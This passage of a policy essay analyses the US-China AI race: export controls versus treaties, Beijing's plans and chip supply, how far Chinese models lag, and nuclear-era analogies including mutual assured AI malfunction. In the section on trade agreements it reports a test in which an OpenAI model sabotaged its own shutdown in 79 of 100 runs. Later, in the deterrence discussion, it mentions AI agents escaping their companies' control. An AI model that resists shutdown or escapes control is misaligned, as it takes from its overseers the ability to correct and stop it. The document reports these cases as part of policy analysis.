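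Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise rather than pursue a treaty. They cite estimates that the half-life of this advantage is five to ten years. Taken literally, that would leave 76% to 87% of it after two years but only 6% to 25% after twenty. Denial therefore suits people who expect AGI soon much better than people who expect a long contest.

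Keeping chips out of China also requires some of the monitoring that Dodge and Hochberg call impossible. The United States has to know where the chips go, and the same knowledge would help it check a limit on large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that a treaty would also have to cover the chips that China already has or makes itself. They could add that imperfect export controls still slow China down, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys puts that side behind.

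Drexel, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, gives the main reply, although he does not name those he is answering. He argues that rivals can agree on controls out of self-interest, without good faith, as Washington and Moscow did when both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks such rules could emerge for autonomous weapons and AI-assisted gene editing, and that the country that writes them will gain influence.

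The argument from trade agreements is weaker for AI because a government can profit by breaking a trade rule but may not profit from secretly building an AI system it cannot control. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow shutdown. China has as much reason as the United States to avoid such behaviour in a more powerful system.

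Whether inspectors could catch a cheater in time depends on how quickly cheating would give a decisive advantage. For example, inspectors with a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project would have about a 66% chance of finding it within three years, but only 16% within six months. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, even fairly good inspectors would be too slow, which is why he expects a treaty to collapse. If the advantage takes years to build, the same inspectors could deter many violations.

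The objections about verification apply mainly to limits on what each country may build. Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, which does not require either side to inspect the other's models. Ferguson, who rejects broad arms control, thinks the two countries might still cooperate to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists.

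## What China is doing

The argument for reaching AGI first assumes that China is trying to get there first too. Whether it is depends on what its leaders want, how much money and computing power they commit, and how good Chinese models are. These are easy to confuse, but a Chinese company can build a model nearly as good as OpenAI's without any national plan to reach AGI, and a government that badly wanted AGI might still lack the chips.

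### What Beijing has announced

China's main AI policy is about adoption. In the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council (2025) told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though this rate will be hard to measure. The initiative does not mention AGI in its goals or in its measures on models, data and computing power. Those measures do include research on new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which an attempt at AGI would also need.

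The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. In *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua translated the draft's wording as a pledge to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The phrase comes at the end of a list that includes AI agents and robots. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

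People have drawn different conclusions from that phrase. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages and suggests that the drafters did not understand its importance. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, sees deliberate restraint. She infers that officials consider AGI a longer-term goal because the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves it out.

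Costigan also translates the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI and thinks it implies less human-like ability than American definitions do. Xinhua itself uses "artificial general intelligence", which weakens that distinction. Her comparison of the two documents is better evidence because it does not depend on the translation.

The plan's most urgent language is also easy to misread. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China would use "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other fields. In Euclera's translation, the chapter on core technologies promises "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and several other products, but does not list AI among its examples. The translated plan also promises to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but as one item in a brain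 research programme that includes treatments for disease.

Officials, banks and companies must read Beijing's public plans to follow them, so the plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants them to work on. If China were mobilising nationally for AGI, the plans would almost certainly mention it. But they are poor evidence of secret work, or of what China's leaders would do if AGI looked close, so Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public".

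Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, went further in The Wire China in 2025, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that there was no sign of a large government project to build it. But according to Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the military's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which would put China in a contest over military AI whether or not anyone reached AGI.

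### What Chinese companies want

Some of China's leading developers aim to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company remained committed to AGI, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report published that August by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

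The Chinese government does not necessarily share these ambitions. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes that Chinese laboratories compete with one another to survive, and that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before its success in January 2025. But he adds that Beijing can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and has pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

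Charles Sun of Yale explains in the DigiChina collection how officials can influence companies without ordering them to build a particular model. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government offices compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. These incentives reward companies for buying Chinese hardware and serving public customers, not for getting closer to AGI.

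A company may also want the best model because customers will pay for it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has argued that greater intelligence matters more in business software, where it raises productivity and profits, than in consumer products. Announcing a plan for AGI may also impress investors and recruits in China, as it does in the United States.

### Spending and computing power

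*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a House committee in April, compares the two countries' investment. Chan studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution. The table combines his figures with Rhodium's, including an estimate of computing power that Rhodium takes from the research group Epoch AI.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans, as of April 2026 | $650 billion in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $53 billion in three years by Alibaba |
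| Data-centre spending by AI companies, 2022 and 2023 | 5 times China's | |
| Data-centre spending by AI companies, 2025 | 10 times China's | |
| Share of the world's AI computing power, April 2025 | 75% | 15% |

The first row compares four American companies with Alibaba alone. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year and the American companies' plans to about $163 billion each, roughly nine times as much, which is close to Rhodium's ratio for 2025. The American advantage in computing power was only five to one, partly because much of the equipment was bought when the spending gap was smaller. National shares may also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

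These figures make a secret Chinese project on an American scale less likely. To run one with 15% of the world's computing power, China would have had to divert much of that power from companies that were already short of it. But the figures do not show that China does not want to compete, since American export controls limit what its companies can buy.

The supply of chips, rather than electricity, limits China's AI computing. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Huawei hardware the same electricity would provide the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match the United States if China could make the chips.

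Rhodium expects Chinese factories to make enough processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, depending on what share of the processors work and how much factory space is given to making them. A shortage of the fast memory these chips need could keep Huawei well below the higher figure. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025.

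The best evidence that China isn't sprinting to AGI is that Beijing restricts purchases of advanced American chips. Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, but Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy it. Graylin reports that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold. If Chinese leaders expected AGI within two or three years, they would have a strong reason to buy every good chip they could. But the restriction would also fit a longer race in which Beijing gave up computing power now to help Huawei catch up.

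China's crash programme is for making chips. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like" and says American export controls in 2022 and 2023, along with earlier ones on Huawei, greatly accelerated it. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% of the market before 2023. If the programme succeeds, China could attempt AGI later with computing power that the United States cannot cut off.

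### Whether Beijing has centralised computing

Beijing has centralised the planning of data centres but has not pooled their chips in a single project. Under the Five-Year Plan, a national platform will monitor computing power and direct work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments had rushed to build data centres without considering demand, and that the plan gives the central government more say over where they are built.

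The aim is to waste less computing capacity. Schaefer cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put the use of cloud computing at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Many Chinese organisations run their own small installations, which use scarce chips less efficiently than a large cloud company can.

A government in a hurry to build AGI would give its best clusters to one or two laboratories, because developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips working closely together. The Chinese network spreads computing power among many users, and the plan aims to make it cheaper for small businesses. But the plan also includes exploring very large clusters, and a government that can already direct computing work across the country could favour a chosen laboratory more quickly than one without that ability.

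### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between American and Chinese models in months. If an American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model first matches it in June, the lag is five months. Estimates vary because researchers compare different models and abilities. The table includes a test by Britain's AISI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
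|---|---|---|
| Graylin, 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | About 4 months |
| AISI | Two leading Chinese models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Chan, April 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | Several months or more |
| Rhodium Group, August 2026 | Chinese and American models since 2023, on Epoch's general index | 3 to 14 months |

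Epoch's open-weight figure is an imperfect measure of China, since American companies publish some weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs private. All these comparisons also depend on when a model becomes available for testing. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, and laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, so the American lead in research may be longer than it appears from public scores.

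Most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones overlap at three to seven months, which is close enough for Chinese models to be useful substitutes in ordinary work. In June David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said American companies had told him privately that they used Chinese models despite misgivings because the models cost 5% as much. A few months can matter much more in hacking, as Mythos showed.

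Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the best-known sign that the gap has narrowed. But the leaderboard that Sacks cited measures only coding, and Rhodium reports that every model to set a new high on Epoch's broader index since 2023 has been American.

Moonshot has partly compensated for its shortage of chips with better methods. Rhodium writes that a technique in Kimi K3 reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient while using less than 2% more computing. Ten improvements of that size would together make training about 9.3 times as efficient, nearly enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American laboratories can use them and regain the advantage.

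Liang does not think efficiency has closed the gap. In May he reportedly told investors that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time while Chinese ones used tens of billions, and that Chinese companies lacked the computing power to train models that large. He blamed the same shortage for the gaps in talent and applications, since researchers learn by running experiments and prefer to work where they can run many. He had some reason to stress the shortage, since the investors' money could buy more chips.

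### The copying charge

American companies say that Chinese developers stay close behind American ones through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns run through networks of disguised accounts.

The House committee called its April hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious and that companies should stop them, but that such campaigns could not fully explain China's progress. He argued that distillation improves a model only up to a point. He also cited technical papers that American researchers recognise as original, and data showing that up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese.

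Published research shows that Chinese laboratories could make much of this progress themselves, but it doesn't show how a particular model got its abilities. A company can invent a better architecture and then train it on answers from a rival's model. Graylin says that most laboratories around the world distil one another's models. He adds that the American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own when it had adapted it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. His claims weaken the idea that only China copies, but they don't show how much copying helps.

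Outsiders cannot yet tell how much invention, distillation, smuggled chips and rented computers have each contributed to Chinese models. Rhodium says finding out would require records of who uses American chips and who sends suspicious numbers of questions to American models. The November limits on chips that Chinese customers rent overseas could provide indirect evidence. If Chinese models fall much further behind over the next year or two while distillation continues as before, rented chips were probably important. If the gap stays the same, Chinese companies either did not need rented chips much or found other ways around the rules.

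### Several races, one race, or a race still to come

Chan thinks the idea of a single race misses what China is trying to do. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), a Brookings podcast, he describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning it takes the technology very seriously without making AGI the goal. He sees separate contests over making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them and putting AI into machines. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, also described several races. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, the Five-Year Plan emphasizes broad use rather than frontier research alone.

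China is doing well in some of these contests. Rhodium found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 and American ones for 31%. Chinese companies make most of the parts for humanoid robots, and the government has made robots a main target of a $138 billion investment fund. American companies earn far more from selling access to their models, and they lead in self-driving cars.

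Those who see one close race can point to the companies' stated goals, the small gap and the tone of Chinese policy. Chorzempa finds the Five-Year Plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan refers to "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions. Edelman agrees with Chan that "race" is too simple a word, but he thinks the idea shapes Chinese policy more deeply than American policy. In his view, American officials often use it to justify decisions they have already made.

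Adoption could also be a route to AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, on a model that would act in the physical world, observe the results and learn from them continuously. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the city's AGI projects expose AI to real-world problems for a similar purpose. If this method works, China's robots and factories could help it reach AGI, and Chan's separate races would partly merge. But factories also buy robots to save money, so rising robot sales alone are not evidence of a plan for AGI.

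China could also join an AGI race later. Rhodium argues that Beijing had accepted "good enough" models until Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a frontier model could find security flaws. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called this "one-way transparency", because Americans could now see weaknesses in Chinese systems while China could not see weaknesses in American ones. A government might want a model like Mythos for defence even if it doubted that anyone would reach AGI. American capabilities, rather than American rhetoric, could then draw China into a race.

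Some future decisions would help to show which account is right.

| What to watch | If China is running several races | If China is racing to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Go to many companies and public services | Go mainly to one or two laboratories |
| Foreign chips | Beijing limits purchases to help Chinese chip makers | Beijing lets laboratories buy all they can |
| The annual work report | Stresses adoption | Gives AGI money and a deadline |
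| The best Chinese models | Companies keep publishing the weights | Beijing keeps them in the country |

A government joining the race would move from the middle column to the right-hand one. A better Chinese model would not be enough to show this move, because Chinese models would improve under every account. The new companies' data centres would not be enough either, unless outsiders could tell whether the centres were being used to train a frontier model or to serve ordinary customers.

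The first three rows so far fit the middle column, as far as outsiders can tell, but the fourth is less certain. Xi praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), laboratory leaders there said they felt no government pressure to close their models, even though Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits would suggest that Chinese leaders had begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets. If companies themselves chose to stop publishing their models, the reason might only be money. Free models bring in little revenue, and some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence.

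## The comparison with the nuclear arms race

People who expect a race to AGI often compare it to the history of nuclear weapons. They draw on different parts of that history, and some of their recommendations contradict one another.

Some use the comparison to call for faster AI development. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Others use the comparison to warn against exaggerating threats. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two past American mistakes about rivals' weapons.

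In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take nuclear deterrence as their model. They oppose an AI Manhattan Project because rivals would see it as a bid for domination and try to stop it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants arms control and a new détente, like the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s.

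### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, traced the official estimates in a 1968 study included in a released file (CIA, 1970).

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
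|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The United States had more operational ICBMs than the Soviet Union in 1961, but sources differ on the size of the lead. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner quoted by Belfield and Ruhl, put the American total at about 40. He also wrote that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet missiles, which would make the lead ten to one. However, the conclusions of the declassified text, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), give a range of 10 to 25 Soviet missiles, which would make the lead between 1.6 and 4 to one. Analysts later lowered that range, so Ellsberg's number may be closer to the truth.

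Aerial and satellite photography corrected the mistake, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* By September 1961 analysts had identified three ICBM complexes, all still under construction, and suspected two more. They had good coverage of over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and many of the sites they had previously suspected were empty.

Stoertz explains why the estimates were so wrong. Analysts had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none of production or deployment. They reasoned correctly that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles, but then assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many as they could. The leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, said in a draft briefing note in early 1961 that he would have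 preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out.

Some officials had been closer to the truth. In April 1960 a group of military and intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site. The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, usually gave higher figures than the other services. As late as September 1961 it put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, arguing in part that Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability".

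The Soviet threat was nevertheless real. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American build-up hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. It may have, but Soviet engineers were not waiting for an American example. They attempted 26 launches of new rockets in less than nine months of 1961.

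### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a large effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. Smaller-scale reactor research continued. The US Army formally set up the Manhattan Project's organisation that August, two months after the race with Germany had ended.

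The Allies did not know this. British intelligence officers came to doubt that Germany was close to a bomb, but the best confirmation came in November 1944, when an American mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage. By then, 29 months had passed since the decision in Berlin, and the United States was spending about 0.4% of its economic output on its own bomb project.

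The work went on partly because the war with Japan was not over and the factories were nearly ready. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the project at the end of that year after hearing that Germany had given up its own effort to build a bomb. He later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the theory worked, while others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific.

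Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. The case therefore supports reviewing a race once it is under way more than it supports refusing to start one. A government that begins a crash programme because of a rival could say in advance what evidence would make it stop. Nobody had done this in 1942, and by the time the evidence arrived, the project was serving other purposes.

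Belfield and Ruhl chose both cases as examples of mistakes, so the cases cannot show how often fears of a rival are wrong. American officials have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before the date the CIA thought most likely. The success of China's DeepSeek in January 2025 also surprised many American officials and developers.

The missile gap shows that a country's ability to build something is poor evidence that it has decided to. China has talented engineers and plenty of electricity, but the Soviet Union also had the means to build more ICBMs in 1960 than it did. Anyone who claims that Beijing is secretly sprinting towards AGI therefore needs evidence of the decision as well. Denying it requires a search of enough of the right places, like the one satellites had provided by late 1961.

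### Bombs and models compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting capability | Satellites can count silos and bombers | Outsiders can count many chips and data centres, but not what an unreleased model can do |
| Civilian use | Many uses for reactors, almost none for warheads | The same model can serve an office and an army |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most models, and anyone can copy published weights |
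| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Finish line | A test explosion | None that rivals agree on |
| Destructive effect | Sudden and obvious | Often gradual, hidden or disputed |
| Verification | Inspectors can count launchers and track nuclear material | Inspectors could count chips, but would struggle to tell what the chips are computing |

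Without a finish line, it is hard to tell whether a rival has won the AI race. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the United States learned of the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, when paper filters on weather aircraft collected radioactive particles. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it. The essay notes that no similar device will detect the first superintelligence. Experts may argue for years about whether a given system qualifies.

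The same essay warns that the comparison may exaggerate how fast AI changes the balance of power. Electricity took decades to spread through economies, and countries gained more from using it than from inventing it. This argument is persuasive for factories and government offices but less so for hacking, where a model like Mythos can matter within weeks.

The AI race most resembles the nuclear arms race in its dependence on scarce inputs, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, disputes that this is a chokepoint, because a developer can combine many weaker chips or improve its software. Those workarounds weaken the resemblance but don't remove it, because they take extra electricity and time.

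The similarity ends once someone has built the bomb or the model. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to test one, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. A thief who copies a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Keeping uranium from a rival can therefore remain effective for decades after a bomb design leaks, while limits on chips do less once a model leaks.

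Nuclear strategists also never had to consider whether a warhead would pursue its own aims. If a state might lose control of the AI it builds, winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it, which changes rivals' incentives for restraint.

### Whether AI is a weapon at all

Khlaaf and Myers West object to talk of an arms race because AI is not itself a weapon. Lewis makes the same point, describing AI as a software tool that companies develop for profit, so he would measure success by revenue and market share. He says people used the term "arms race" for the competition between European navies in the late 19th century, then for the rearmament of the 1930s and for nuclear missiles. In each case, people could count ships or missiles to see which side was ahead. He thinks people who declare a new arms race usually want more spending, an issue to use against those in office, or action against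 some danger.

But a technology can change military power without being a weapon. Railways helped Prussia get its army to the French border in 1870 faster than France expected. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the military value of advanced AI would lie more in speeding up research on every kind of weapon than in any single weapon. A country far ahead in AI could then keep producing new weapons before its rivals had countered the last ones.

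In 2026 the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, using a Palantir system that included Anthropic's Claude to analyse data. Niall Ferguson, who cites the report, thinks such accounts almost certainly exaggerate what AI contributed, but says they still frighten America's adversaries. Arguably, military AI can be part of an arms race while most commercial AI is not, and governments will find it hard to tell the two apart.

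### Whether even the nuclear rivals raced

Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, go further and argue that "arms race" misdescribes nuclear history itself. The term suggests that each side builds because the other does. They cite two classified American studies, finished by RAND in 1973 and the Pentagon in 1981, that looked for this pattern in the Cold War and found only slow, uneven responses. Each country's weapons reflected its own strategy, budget and institutions. Interviews with former Soviet officials suggested that the main cause of the Soviet build-up was an industrial commission that wanted steady production.

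China is another of their examples. It kept a small nuclear force for about half a century while the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. It began expanding that force rapidly only in recent years, although the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80% since the fall of the Berlin Wall. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in the late 1970s, said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

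The three work or have worked at conservative institutions and want the United States to be free to enlarge its nuclear forces, a policy that critics oppose by warning of an arms race. Their evidence counts against a tight cycle of action and reaction, but they concede that rivals respond to each other. The missile gap is an awkward case for them, because American leaders were reacting to a Soviet force they had greatly overestimated.

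Applied to AI, their argument weakens the case of both hawks and doves. If countries build AI mostly for domestic reasons, an American slowdown would not by itself persuade China to slow down, and the United States would not have to build quickly in response to China. Much of the spending on AI in the United States comes from American companies competing with each other, which is hard to call a response to China. By the strict definition, the current competition is at most partly an arms race.

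### Mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, and it gave both sides a reason not to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI version, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and his co-authors are Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Weeks earlier, Wang had told Trump that America must win the "AI War".

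Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore regard an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, whatever its builders promised.
3. Those rivals could find out about the project by spying, since it would need huge data centres and many staff.
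4. They could then damage it, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the last resort with missiles.
5. Each state, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for domination.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the basic threat to arise whether or not anyone plans it. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance which activities would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals check what happens inside. They find precedents in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable, and in the Open Skies agreement, which let countries fly over one another's territory.

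They mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research. Jason Ross Arnold replied in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to detect it in advance. Governments can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek showed how much a company can do with fewer chips. Progress could also come suddenly or from several laboratories at once. A government would lose the race if it missed the signs, and could start a war if it mistook an ordinary cloud-computing project for intelligence recursion.

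The Second World War shows the danger of false alarms. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sabotaged a plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear researchers, eight months after Berlin had decided against a large bomb effort. Later attacks on the same supply killed Norwegian civilians. The saboteurs risked little by acting on poor information because they were already at war with Germany, but the United States and China are not at war and would risk a great deal by doing the same.

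A second problem is that the threat of sabotage may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state which stops its own project loses it, just as it would if the project were sabotaged. Suppose a project costs $50 billion, success would be worth $1 trillion to the state, and sabotage works nine times in ten. Carrying on costs $50 billion and has an expected value of $100 billion, so the state carries on. To deter it, sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time, or the attacker would have to threaten something besides the project.

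In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer both objections. They say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the risk. A state that pressed on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme more than it resembles mutual destruction, since the attack comes before the weapon exists. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which his organisation funds and which also published Arnold's criticism.

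Their first answer is fair, but it makes MAIM more a description of a danger than a remedy for it. The comparison with Iran is also a weak argument for MAIM, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China or the United States could.

The two sides also disagree about timing. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, identifies the underlying assumption that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

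Better security could make the scheme less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Yet companies have good reasons to improve security, since it also helps prevent theft and stop their own AI agents from escaping. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War and would make the AI industry resilient, so that attacking it would achieve little. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war.

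Both lessons have some basis in history. The superpowers left their cities open to attack but protected the missiles they would use to retaliate. A data centre has no exact counterpart in that arrangement. A rival may be tempted to strike a vulnerable one early, or may fear what is going on inside a well-protected one.

MAIM also assumes that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that no state could be confident of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, because it could never test the attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe,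 so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

### Nuclear arms control as a precedent

Niall Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China, expecting to fall behind for good, might act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. He wrote this in early June 2026, before Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI.

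His comparison also raises a doubt about decisive strategic advantage. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, much longer than the lead of several months that most estimates give American AI. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists came close to winning China's civil war. American leaders had few bombs at first and chose not to use them to force Moscow to submit. The most powerful weapon of its day did not by itself bring lasting dominance, though a state with superintelligence might have more options.

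The superpowers' first limits on nuclear weapons covered things they could check. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They still allowed underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Their 1972 agreement capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, which added warheads without breaking the limit.

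A limit on the computing power used to train AI could fail in the same way. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would argue about whose methods had improved most.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also write in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are so alike that an inspector able to tell them apart would also learn a country's military and commercial secrets. This supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's case against any AI treaty. Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. A company might join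 to win government contracts. The plan would give large companies a role in writing the rules, which critics of regulatory capture fear. A state could also hide a military system by leaving off the mark.

### Which uses of the comparison hold up

The original Manhattan Project offers little support for the call for an AI version. The physicists of 1942 had a particular device in mind and could tell when it worked. An American government programme for AGI would have no such test, and it would need data centres that China could see. The government might still build those data centres faster than companies could, but whether that would be wise depends on what China is doing and whether anyone can control the result, and the wartime project is not evidence on either question.

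The warning about threat inflation is more useful, provided people treat it as a reason to demand evidence and not as proof that a rival is harmless. Congress could ask anyone who cites a Chinese lead what they have counted, how they know Beijing has chosen to pursue AGI, and what finding would change their mind. Those questions would have exposed the weakness of the missile estimates in 1960 and would be equally useful against complacency.

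Deterrence by sabotage is more convincing as an account of how a race could lead to war than as a plan for peace. The plan requires each government to have reliable knowledge of its rival's progress, which neither is known to have, and its final threat is a missile strike on a nuclear power.

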